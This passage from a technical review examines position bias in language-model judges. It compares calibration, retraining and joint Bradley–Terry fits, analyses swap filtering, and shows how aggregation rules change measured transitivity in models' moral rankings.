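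| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

PriDe beat both kinds of blank prompt on five of the six judges, which supports estimating the bias from real pairs. CalibraEval did better than PriDe, though only slightly on the judges that were already consistent. Accuracy changed less than agreement. On the RewardBench dataset, ChatGPT's accuracy was 65.3% without correction, 66.4% with PriDe and 67.1% with CalibraEval.

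These figures don't show that either method saves model calls, because both used the entire test set for estimation. A researcher who has already asked about every pair in both orders can average the answers. However, Li and colleagues also tested CalibraEval on smaller samples, and with ChatGPT a tenth of the data gave more than 85% of the improvement from the full set.

A calibration curve also can't correct a position bias that varies between pairs. It applies the same correction to two pairs with the same observed probability, even if the bias favored the first slot in one and the second slot in the other. GPT-OSS-120b's flips are split evenly between the two slots, so a curve would leave most of them uncorrected, as would PriDe.

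### Training the bias away

A newer comparison ranks the two methods differently. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, used both as baselines for a method that retrains the model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their version, PA-GRPO, puts the answers from both orders of a pair into one group. An answer earns a point for being correct and another if its counterpart in the other order picks the same response, and it loses a point for each failure. A correct answer therefore gains little if the model picks the other response when the order is reversed.

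The next table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the same response in both orders. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions, while JudgeBench has pairs in which one response is objectively more correct.

| Model and benchmark | No correction | PriDe | CalibraEval | Ordinary GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 25.2 | 46.2 | 42.1 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
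| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 56.3 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 83.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 34.8 | 16.2 | 15.7 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 45.5 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 62.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

Across the four judging benchmarks, PriDe raised consistency in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. CalibraEval raised it in 8 and beat PriDe in only 3. One possible reason for the reversal is that CalibraEval's correction was estimated from a small set here, whereas Li and colleagues used all the data.

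PriDe failed in only one case, but severely, with Llama changing its verdict on 84% of JudgeBench pairs even after the correction. Noise alone can't produce a rate above 50%, so a strong bias must have remained on most pairs. The global prior must have been badly wrong for those pairs.

Training beat both corrections by a wide margin, but permutation-awareness explains only part of that margin. Ordinary GRPO, which treats the two orders as unrelated prompts, raised Llama's consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 80.6%. Reasoning also contributes, since the PA-GRPO figures come from models that reason before answering and the uncorrected figures come from models that answer directly. When the untrained Llama wrote out its reasoning, its consistency on MT-Bench rose to 68.2%, well above PriDe's result.

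The training also left some bias that the usual swap doesn't detect. On PreferenceBench, the trained Llama was consistent on 87.2% of pairs when slot and label changed together, as they had in training. It was consistent on 62.8% when only the labels changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. A slot bias and a label bias of similar size in opposite directions would produce this pattern, because the training penalised only their sum, which would be close to zero.

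For a study of a model's values, retraining has a more basic problem because it needs correct answers, and a comparison between cruelty to cats and graffiti on a courthouse has none. Even if people agreed on the answers, the researcher would be measuring the retrained model's preferences instead of the original model's.

### Estimating the bias and the ranking in one fit

PriDe estimates the bias without assuming anything about how the options rank. A researcher who assumes the Bradley–Terry model can estimate b and all the options' strengths in one fit. Davidson and Beaver introduced the order term as a multiplier on the odds. Here b is the logarithm of that multiplier, so a b of 1.0 multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by e, about 2.7.

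The fit is a logistic regression with one row per answer. Each option has a column containing 1 in rows that predict its win, −1 in rows that predict its opponent's win and 0 in rows where it doesn't appear. One more column, with coefficient b, contains 1 if the option whose win the row predicts came first and −1 if it came second. The strengths have no natural zero, so the researcher fixes their sum at zero.

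The design must let the regression separate b from the strengths. Cai and colleagues, whose method is called DIAL, give an exact test. The data determine b if the comparisons link all the options and at least one closed loop of comparisons has a nonzero total. To compute a loop's total, the researcher adds 1 for each step from the first-printed option to the second and subtracts 1 for each step the other way.

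The three violations show why. Adding the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A cancels the strengths and leaves only a multiple of b. If A came first against B, B against C, and C against A, the log-odds are 1.3, 1.3 and 0.4. Their sum is 3.0 and the order total is 3, so b is 3.0 / 3 = 1.0.

Three terms that are each +1 or −1 can't sum to zero, so any triad is enough to determine b, even if the model was shown each pair only once. A design without triads can fail. Suppose a researcher compares several care violations only with authority violations, and always prints the care violation first. Every loop then has a total of zero, and a model that favours the first slot would give the same data as one that rates care violations as worse.

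A triad determines b only if the Bradley–Terry model is true. If it isn't, the fitted b can include the effect of a real cycle as well as position bias. A swap pair is a two-step loop with an order total of 2, and it determines b without any assumption about other pairs. A study of transitivity should therefore estimate b from swap pairs and fit a separate gap for each pair instead of computing the gaps from strengths.

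### How well the joint fit works

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models on three sets of chatbot responses, always in both orders. The fitted values of b varied in size and direction between judges and roughly followed the judges' flip rates. To test the order term, the researchers took five order-sensitive judges and discarded all but 5% of the swapped copies. A fit that ignored order then predicted human preferences much worse, while the fit with an order term stayed stable. It also stayed stable when they added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time. (DIAL then uses a limited number of human labels to move the models' ranking toward human preferences, a step that a study of a model's own values doesn't need.)

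In a simulation with 20,000 judgments from four simulated judges on ten items, the typical error in b was 0.039, against 0.68 for methods that assume b is zero. When the researchers let the pull vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.0, the error rose to 0.114. Agreement with the true ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), fell from 0.978 to 0.932.

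That is a mild loss, but the design was favorable. Ten items make 45 pairs, so each judge judged each pair about 111 times, roughly a quarter of them in the less common order. The two orders of a pair could then offset each other, which can't happen when the model judges each pair only once.

Fitting an order term also avoids a problem with averaged probabilities. Cai and colleagues prove that if b isn't zero, these averages generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, even when the model is true of the judge. For the three violations and a b of 1.0, the misfit is negligible. The log-odds of the averaged probabilities are 0.236 for each of the two smaller gaps and 0.475 for the larger one, where an exact fit would need 0.473. For gaps of 3, 3 and 6 and a b of 2.35, they are 1.56, 1.56 and 4.35. An exact fit would need 3.12 for the largest gap, so a test of the model would wrongly reject it.

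The regression has no finite solution if a judge always picks the first slot or if its verdicts fit a ranking perfectly. The researcher then has to add a penalty or a prior distribution to keep the estimates finite. Repeated judgments of the same pair aren't independent evidence about b, because that pair may be atypical. Cai and colleagues group judgments by pair when they calculate standard errors. Without the grouping, the intervals became too narrow as data accumulated.

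### Three judges with very different biases

*BayesJudge* combines an order term with ties and human raters. Each comparison has its own preference θ and its own tendency toward a tie τ, and each language model has one position bias β. When A comes first, the scores for "A wins", "tie" and "B wins" are

θ + β, τ, and −θ − β.

When A comes second, β changes sign. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one gives the three probabilities. The tie score cancels out of the odds of A against B, so frequent ties don't distort the estimate of β.

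The comparisons here share no strengths, so a triad can't determine the bias. Judging a pair in one order gives only θ + β, and the proof of identification requires both orders. Without shared strengths, however, the preferences don't have to fit any ranking.

The log-odds of A against B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first, so β is half of the Bradley–Terry b. Using a published β as b therefore underestimates the bias by half. The flip counts provide a check, since the ratio of first-slot to second-slot flips should equal e^(2b), with or without ties. The table shows the results of both calculations for the three judges of news summaries. Negative values indicate a bias toward the second slot.

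| Judge | First-slot flips | Second-slot flips | Estimated β | b, from β | b, from the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | −1.14 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | −4.70 | −3.34 |

For the first two judges, a simple calculation gives nearly the same answer as the full model. Claude's two estimates are far apart because its ratio depends on a single first-slot flip. A second such flip would have moved the last figure to −2.99.

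These values of b (taken from β) mean that when two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, DeepSeek picks the second 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude 99%. DeepSeek's lopsided flips suggest a small bias, although *BayesJudge* calls it effectively position-invariant because its interval for β includes zero.

All three judges ran at temperature zero. If their answers were deterministic and each had a constant bias toward the second slot, none could have produced a first-slot flip. GPT-4o-mini's 27 first-slot flips and DeepSeek's 38 must therefore come from remaining noise or from a bias that changes direction between pairs, and estimating one β per judge doesn't show which.

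The estimates may also be too small when the bias is large. In a test with simulated judges, the method estimated β as 0.01 when the true value was 0, but as 1.40 when it was 2.0. The model's prior distribution pulls β toward zero, but hundreds of comparisons should outweigh the prior. The approximations that let the method process comparisons one at a time are a likelier cause. The shortfall is 1.2 on the log-odds scale, so the bias left after subtraction is enough to reverse the judgments on many close pairs.

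*BayesJudge* argues that combining judges with different biases lets their position effects cancel. This could work for judges with opposite biases, but these three all favor the second slot, so pooling them without a correction would leave a second-slot bias.

For a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 on this task, subtraction isn't a practical correction for close pairs. With a b of −4.70 and a gap of 0.3, the judge gives the first slot a probability of 0.012 if it holds the stronger option and 0.007 if it holds the weaker one. To tell which option is stronger, the researcher would need to know b to within 0.3, but the two estimates differ by 1.36.

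## Keeping only the pairs whose verdict survives a swap

When a bias is too strong to subtract, a researcher can discard the pairs whose verdicts it determined. In swap filtering, the researcher asks the model about every pair in both orders, keeps the pairs in which the same option wins both times, and discards the rest. This takes as many calls as averaging but needs only written verdicts, so it works even when the provider hides the probabilities.

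The tie rule uses the same two verdicts as filtering, but when the verdict flips, it records half a win for each option, while filtering discards the pair. The table shows the difference for the three invented violations, with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, when b is 0.5.

| Pair | Log-odds, stronger first | Log-odds, stronger second | Filtering | Tie rule | Averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
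| A against B | 0.8 | −0.2 | Dropped | Tie | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.8 | −0.2 | Dropped | Tie | 0.3 |
| A against C | 1.1 | 0.1 | A wins | A wins | 0.6 |

The tie rule gives A 1.5 wins, B 1 and C 0.5, which is the correct ranking. Filtering leaves only the verdict that A beats C, which fits three of the six possible rankings, and leaves no triad to test.

### The case for filtering

A verdict that survives a swap can't come from position alone, so a judge that always picks the first option contributes no pairs. If the bias is constant and the verdict is the option with the higher probability, every surviving verdict is correct, because the winner was chosen even in the less favored position.

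Verdicts that survive the swap are correct even under some biases that make averaging give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, A gained 1.0 from coming first and B only 0.2, so averaging named A the worse act although B was. The log-odds in the two orders were 0.7 and −0.5, so the verdict flipped and filtering would drop the pair. An option that wins from both slots is the stronger one as long as the bias favors the same slot whichever option is in it. This guarantee fails if the bias favors whichever slot A is in, because swapping cannot distinguish that bias from a preference for A.

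Filtering doesn't remove noise, however. Suppose the judge's answer is sampled once in each order, and A wins with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other. Then A wins both with probability p₁p₂, and B wins both with probability (1−p₁)(1−p₂). Under the Bradley–Terry model with a slot shift b, the ratio of these probabilities is e^(2d), where d is A's strength minus B's, so b cancels. But when the gap in strength is 0.3, the weaker option still wins 35% of the surviving pairs, and half of all pairs would survive even if the judge answered by coin toss. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to sampled survivors also estimates every strength at twice its true value.

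*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) compared verdicts that survived a swap with human preferences. Five judges chose the better of two edits of the same image, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Accuracy when it names a winner, one order | Pairs kept after filtering | Accuracy on kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
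| Kimi K2.5 | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o with the VIEScore rubric | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

The gains are mostly arithmetic, so they are weak evidence that the dropped pairs were worthless. A flipped pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on average, regardless of how much information the judge has about it. Removing flipped pairs therefore raises accuracy if the remaining verdicts are mostly right and lowers it if they are mostly wrong. Qwen's remaining verdicts were mostly wrong, which shows that a verdict can be independent of order and still disagree with people.

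### Which pairs survive

With a constant shift b, swapping the order changes the verdict for every pair whose gap in strength is smaller than |b|, so filtering drops the close comparisons and keeps the easy ones. This changes any average taken over the remaining pairs.

Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, filtered moral choices in this way. They gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife, and has to choose between telling her sister-in-law the truth and protecting her brother. They used four prompts for each dilemma, combining two wordings with both orders of the actions. To measure the models' values, they kept only the dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer to all four prompts, and left out nine models whose answers were too rarely consistent. The remaining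 models chose truth over loyalty in 93.5% of the surviving dilemmas, the long term over the short term in 83.7%, the community over the individual in 72.4%, and mercy over justice in 68.5%.

Those percentages probably overstate how one-sided the models are. Suppose a model's log-odds for truth vary across dilemmas with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so that it favors truth in 69% of them. If b is 1.0, only 38% of the dilemmas survive a swap, and the model favors truth in 82% of those. The preference looks stronger because the filter removes the dilemmas in which the model had only a weak preference.

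The size of the problem depends on how many dilemmas the filter removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer across all four prompts on 82.7% of dilemmas, and on 96.1% when only the order changed in the direct wording, so the second wording removed more dilemmas than the swap did. If a model with 82.7% agreement chose truth at the average rate in the dilemmas that were kept, its share over all dilemmas would be between 77% and 95%, depending on what it preferred in the removed ones. For a model at the 47.4% cutoff, the range would be 44% to 97%.

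### Do the close pairs matter for a ranking?

Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs matter little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two verdicts on a pair differ by the gap in strength. With a gap of 0.3, the likelier verdict is only 1.35 times as probable as the other, so a flip is unsurprising and barely worsens the fit. With a gap of 3, it is 20 times as probable, and a flip is strong evidence of an error. Flips on close pairs also tend to average out over many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs tend to push an item's score in one direction. An overall flip rate counts both kinds equally, so flips on close pairs dominate it.

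They first tested the argument in a simulation. Items had normally distributed strengths, and a simulated human chose between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Every simulated judge agreed with this human on exactly 60% of pairs, but some judges' disagreements were spread evenly, while others' were concentrated on pairs of items far apart in strength. The more a judge's disagreements fell on these distant pairs, the worse its ranking matched the true one. The differences between judges shrank when they agreed with the human more often, or when they chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing.

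They then had six models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays. Teachers had also compared the school texts in pairs, and people had scored the essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how many pairs kept their verdict after a swap, and how well the ranking built from each model's verdicts correlated with the human one (Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings).

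| Judge | Texts: all pairs | Texts: closest / furthest quarter | Texts: correlation | Essays: all pairs | Essays: closest / furthest quarter | Essays: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% / 90% | 0.691 | 79% | 74% / 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% / 96% | 0.825 | 73% | 62% / 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% / 92% | 0.755 | 78% | 65% / 94% | 0.726 |
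| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% / 97% | 0.788 | 83% | 77% / 94% | 0.690 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% / 46% | 0.676 | 34% | 19% / 53% | 0.668 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% / 96% | 0.830 | 84% | 78% / 95% | 0.735 |

Gemma-3-4B, the extreme case, kept its verdict after the swap on 22% of the text pairs and 9% of the closest quarter of those pairs. Yet its ranking was not significantly worse than that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. The two GPT models flipped equally often on the texts, but mini ranked the texts much better than nano.

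Across the 12 combinations of judge and corpus, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for close pairs, and neither was statistically significant. Brocai and Becker call the overall link weak and acknowledge that their test had limited power. With 12 points from six judges, 0.56 could also be a moderate link that the test was too small to confirm.

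They state several other limits. Both corpora come from education, and they know of no comparable data for chatbot responses. The essay scores are whole numbers, so many essays tie and the gaps between scores are coarse. When they removed the pairs with tied human scores, all six judges' rankings matched the human ranking slightly better (by 0.01 to 0.06), though a judge gets no credit for correctly ordering essays that tie in the human ranking. They chose small models because larger ones do too well on these corpora for the pattern to show clearly. Teachers' opinions of what students find readable may also differ from what students understand.

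A large model can show the same pattern on a harder task. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared the properties of molecules. Its accuracy was near chance on close pairs and only about 65% on the most distant ones.

Brocai and Becker's results support filtering when the goal is a rough ranking of many items, since the distant pairs provide most of the information such a ranking needs. They support it much less for ranking seven moral principles. Swapping two neighbors in a list of 200 barely changes its correlation with the true ranking, but in a list of seven it lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.96 and may change which principle comes first. Each principle also has only six comparisons, so errors are less likely to average out.

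### Triads disappear faster than pairs

A test of transitivity needs all three pairs in a triad. If each pair survives independently with probability r, all three survive with probability r³. With GPT-5.4-nano, 78% of pairs survive, so 47% of triads would remain complete, or about 17 of the 35 triads among seven principles. With Gemma-3-4B, 22% of pairs survive, so 1% of triads would remain complete, and a study of seven principles would most likely have no complete triads.

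Pairs don't survive independently, because an option far from all the others in quality keeps most of its pairs. Out of 800 triads of summaries for each judge and layout, Zarei and colleagues found that 117 to 161 survived in the worst settings. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53% of pairs, so r³ would predict about 80 surviving triads, fewer than the smallest count they found. The formula is reasonable for planning, but it can underestimate how many triads survive.

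Wasson and colleagues' moral data include a worse case. At the fourth severity level, for which they print both of Grok's rankings, the swap changed 18 of 21 choices. Three pairs survive: physical care over sanctity, authority over loyalty, and emotional care over loyalty. These pairs don't form a triad, and none of them includes fairness or liberty.

The surviving triads are an unusually easy test. With a constant b, all three gaps must exceed |b|, so in a consistent ranking the top and bottom options are more than 2|b| apart. Zarei and colleagues found no cycles among the surviving triads in four of eight settings and at most 1.7% in the others. They point out that zero cycles in 117 triads is compatible with a true rate near 2.5%. But even a precise rate of zero would be little evidence about close options. If a model's underlying preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A were each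 0.3, a b of 0.5 would make all three verdicts flip on a swap, and filtering would delete the whole cycle.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows a related effect that occurs without filtering. When options are equally spaced on a Bradley–Terry scale, the expected share of inconsistent triads falls toward zero as the list grows, because more of the triads in a longer list have members that are far apart. A low share of inconsistent triads can therefore reflect which options a researcher compared as much as how coherent the judge is.

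Sampling noise can still produce cycles among the surviving pairs. If the three invented violations all survive with one sampled answer per order, they form a cycle 19% of the time, only slightly below the 23% for single answers from an unbiased judge.

### What the discarded pairs contain

Deleting the pairs on which a model flips can lose information, because a flip does not always mean that the model had no view. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of this in *Tampered ML*. They took experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw added. Models had to choose the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs, shown in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time in a single order, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs and flipped on 47%. Filtering out the flipped pairs would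 raise its accuracy to about 81% by discarding nearly half the benchmark.

The researchers audited 8,781 cases in which one of 19 models had been right in exactly one order. Claude Opus 4.7 read the model's reasoning from the order it got right, along with a description of the planted flaw, and judged whether the reasoning had found that flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the model had named the altered element and correctly explained why it was a flaw. In 14.4%, it had named the element but given a different reason, and in just eight cases it had found no flaw. Although Claude Opus 4.6 flipped often, it explained the flaw correctly in 92.0% of its cases, compared with 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 73.5% for MiniMax M2.5. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rechecked 160 of Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts; GPT-5.2 agreed with 149 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 136.

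Part of this result follows from the design. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text, so almost any argument for one version had to mention the altered element. Giving the correct reason by accident is less likely. Still, a model that favored the first version because of its position might have cited the real flaw only because it was the best justification available. The audit shows that the models could usually identify the flaw, but not that the flaw decided their choice.

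The audit also used an answer key. In the other order, the same models defended the flawed version, sometimes by arguing the opposite about the same detail. Without the key, a researcher couldn't tell which argument to trust, and moral comparisons have no key. So filtering does discard pairs that the model is able to judge, but researchers can't recover that judgment from the two verdicts alone. They can sometimes recover it by asking a more specific question. On the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in both orders more often when they were told that one version contained a flaw and asked which one.

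Averaging the model's probabilities over both orders is the other way to recover information from pairs with contradictory verdicts, but it doesn't always help. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search results for relevance. On about 75% of the pairs with contradictory verdicts, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. These are hardly cases where the model rated the two results as about equal, but averaging gives a probability near 0.5 and so recovers little. For these pairs, averaging loses about as much information as dropping them.

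Liu and colleagues' OSCAR method keeps every verdict and fits a position term for each judge. Across a whole dataset, this can reveal sensitivity to differences in quality that filtering can miss. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the fit included its position bias, so a researcher who had dismissed this judge as insensitive would have been partly misled by the bias. However, in the same test, the judge that chose the first response more than 99% of the time had a sensitivity of zero even after the adjustment.

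### When fewer pairs are worth more

A small, clean set is best used for training a model on preferences, because the model learns something false from a wrong label, while a researcher can usually replace a missing pair. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains only on pairs for which several internal judges agree after both the wording and the position of the responses are varied. *Users as Annotators* (2025) dropped the least attentive fifth of annotators and got a model with a win rate about 5% higher from less data. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), removing pairs whose labels didn't match a separate reward model's judgments improved results on almost every benchmark. The last two papers filtered by criteria other than a swap, so they support filtering in general but not this particular filter.

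A researcher can also filter the judgments within a pair instead of whole pairs. *CriterAlign* (2026) had a judge compare two pieces of code on many separate criteria and removed the criterion judgments that changed after a swap, which were about a third of the total. The pair stayed in the data, and the remaining criteria decided it. A moral comparison could work the same way if the judge first compared the two acts on intent, harm and so on, although the choice of criteria would shape the ranking.

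When the purpose is to measure a model's own values, the discarded pairs are part of what the researcher wants to know. Economists debated the same problem in studies of people. Some health researchers deleted answers that failed a test of rationality, and Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, asked whether this was "investigating or imposing preferences". Reporting that a model's choices are consistent after deleting every inconsistent one has the same flaw, because the deletion produced the consistency.

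Swap filtering is defensible in such a study if the claim concerns only clear preferences and the report shows what was lost. The researcher can start by counting each outcome of the swap pairs, including ties in only one order, and separating the flips by which slot the judge chose. The researcher can then group all the pairs by an outside measure of closeness, such as human severity ratings, and report each group's survival rate to show which kinds of pairs were lost. A gap estimated only from the surviving pairs would hide this loss.

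The main result should appear with and without the filter. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a survey of 161 people, compared results with and without respondents who failed a consistency test, and the relative sizes of the estimates didn't change. The researchers kept everyone in the final model because such tests may not detect irrationality, and deleting answers could remove valid preferences. For a ranking, it also helps to report the number of complete triads, any options left without a verdict, and how many rankings fit the surviving pairs. At Grok's fourth severity level, there are no complete triads, two principles have no verdict, and 840 of the 5,040 possible rankings fit.

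## How the aggregation rule changes measured transitivity

At its fourth severity level, Grok's answers produce a ranking in either order, but no complete triads remain after filtering. How transitive a model looks therefore depends on how the researcher processes its answers. The table shows how large this effect can be for three invented violations with strengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and with b set to 0.5. The judge is the same in every row, and each number is the probability that the first-named violation wins.

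| Rule | A against B | B against C | A against C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities from both orders | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.638 | Ranking |
| Score flips as ties | Tie | Tie | A wins | Tie contradiction |
| Drop flips | None | None | A wins | No triad |
| One order, with A, B and A first | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.750 | Ranking |
| One order, with B, C and A first | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.750 | Cycle |

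The judge's preferences are the same in every row, but in the last row B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. If a coin toss decides the order of each pair, a quarter of the possible arrangements give this cycle.

### Three tests

How much the aggregation rule matters depends on the transitivity test. Weak stochastic transitivity requires a single ranking in which every option beats each option below it with a probability of at least 0.5. Wasson and colleagues call this the weak utility model, and they also use a stricter version with a threshold of 0.9.

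Under the Bradley–Terry model, the stricter version requires odds of at least 9 to 1 between neighbors in the ranking, so with seven principles the top one would have to beat the bottom one at odds of at least 531,441 to 1. A language model can fail this test without being intransitive if it rates two principles as about equally bad.

The random utility model allows many rankings. Every choice comes from some ranking, drawn at random from a mixture, so the probability that x beats y is the share of the mixture that puts x above y. This limits which probabilities can occur together. If 80% of the rankings put x above y and 70% put y above z, at least 50% must do both, and all of those put x above z. In general,

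P(x beats y) + P(y beats z) − P(x beats z) ≤ 1.

Checking this condition, the triangle inequality, for every choice of x, y and z is a complete test of the model with five options or fewer, but not with seven. Wasson and colleagues had seven options, so they used a linear program to check whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced all 21 probabilities.

Choices can be weakly transitive or fit a mixture of transitive rankings, and they can pass either test while failing the other. In an equal mixture of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. These choices form a cycle even though every ranking in the mixture is transitive. Conversely, if x always beats y and y always beats z, but x beats z only half the time, the choices are weakly transitive but no mixture of transitive rankings can produce them.

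Very decisive choices can narrowly fail the random utility test. If x beats y and y beats z with probability 0.99 each, x must beat z with probability at least 0.98, so 0.97 is a failure. Indecisive choices pass more easily. When all three probabilities in a triad lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the left side of the inequality can't exceed 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum the test allows. The cycle in the last row of the table also passes, with a left side of 0.550 + 0.550 − 0.250 = 0.85.

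This leniency affects any study that averages over orders, because averaging pulls probabilities toward one half. A judge that always picks the first slot averages 0.5 on every pair. An even mixture of all rankings also gives 0.5 on every pair, so this judge passes the random utility test. It also passes weak stochastic transitivity, because every pair is tied.

### What an average can create or destroy

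If two sets of choice probabilities both pass the random utility test, their average also passes. Each set comes from a mixture of rankings, and averaging each ranking's weights in the two mixtures gives a new mixture that produces the averaged probabilities. The new weights are still positive or zero and add up to 1. The sets that pass therefore form a convex region. Two points outside this region can have a midpoint inside it, so averaging two sets that fail can produce one that passes.

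Weak stochastic transitivity lacks this protection. The sets that fit one particular ranking do form a convex region, so if both orders give the same ranking, their average gives it as well. But the sets that fit some ranking or other are a union of many such regions, and the midpoint between two of them can lie outside them all. Wasson and colleagues give an example:

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Result |
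|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Ranking A, B, C |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | Ranking B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

In the same example, averaging destroys one kind of transitivity but creates the other, which the random utility test measures. The second set fails this test because 0.2 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.1, while the average passes with 0.85.

Averaging can also create weak stochastic transitivity, and sometimes it should. With a b of 1.0, the slots made the three violations cycle in opposite directions in two of the arrangements in the earlier table of cycles. These arrangements are the two halves of the same swap pairs, and averaging them gives 0.559, 0.559 and 0.617, which recovers the judge's correct ranking.

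The guarantee for random utility applies only to averaged probabilities. For example, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C could be 0.99, 0.5 and 0.5 in one set, and 0.5, 0.99 and 0.5 in another. Each set fits a random utility model, but averaging their log-odds gives probabilities of 0.909, 0.909 and 0.5, which violate the random utility condition by a wide margin. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with a constant b, swap pairs avoid this problem because averaging their log-odds recovers the true log-odds, and Bradley–Terry choices always fit a random utility model.

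### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues ran all three tests on Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Five models, six severity levels and two orders make 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. The researchers tested each set separately, then tested the average of each model's 12 sets.

| Model | Weakly transitive (of 12) | Passes at 0.9 (of 12) | Fits random utility (of 12) | Levels with the same result in both orders (of 6) | Average of all 12 sets |
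|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Passes both |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Passes both |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Passes both |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes both |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fails both |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 | 4 of 5 |

"Both" in the last column means weak stochastic transitivity and random utility. No average passed at 0.9.

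By chance, 0.24% of patterns of 21 verdicts form a ranking, so 36 out of 60 is far above chance. A slot bias can also produce a ranking, so this result doesn't show that the models were weighing moral principles. The random utility failures are hard to interpret without knowing their size. Llama 4 at the third level, in the original order, passed the 0.9 test but failed random utility, as did GPT-5.2 at the third and fourth levels in the reversed order. These sets follow a ranking decisively, and they may have failed by as little as the 0.97 in the example above.

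Swapping the order changed whether a set was weakly transitive in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, and whether it fitted random utility in 5. The 26 combinations whose ranking or list of violations changed include both very small changes and almost complete reversals. In 14 combinations the model had a ranking in both orders, so it is possible to count how many of the 21 pairs changed winner:

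| Model | Severity levels with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| Gemini | 4, 5 | 17, 20 |
| Grok | 1, 4 | 20, 18 |
| Llama 4 | 5 | 20 |

Between the two presentation orders, the rankings from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek differed mostly by swaps of adjacent items, while those from the other three models nearly reversed. For example, Gemini's fifth-level ranking had physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom in one order, but loyalty at the top and physical care at the bottom in the other.

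At Grok's first level, its choices in the reversed order passed all three tests, the only time Grok passed at 0.9. In the original order, it picked the opposite winner on 20 of the 21 pairs. A researcher who had run only the reversed order would have reported a decisive moral ranking, with loyalty as the worst violation and liberty as the mildest.

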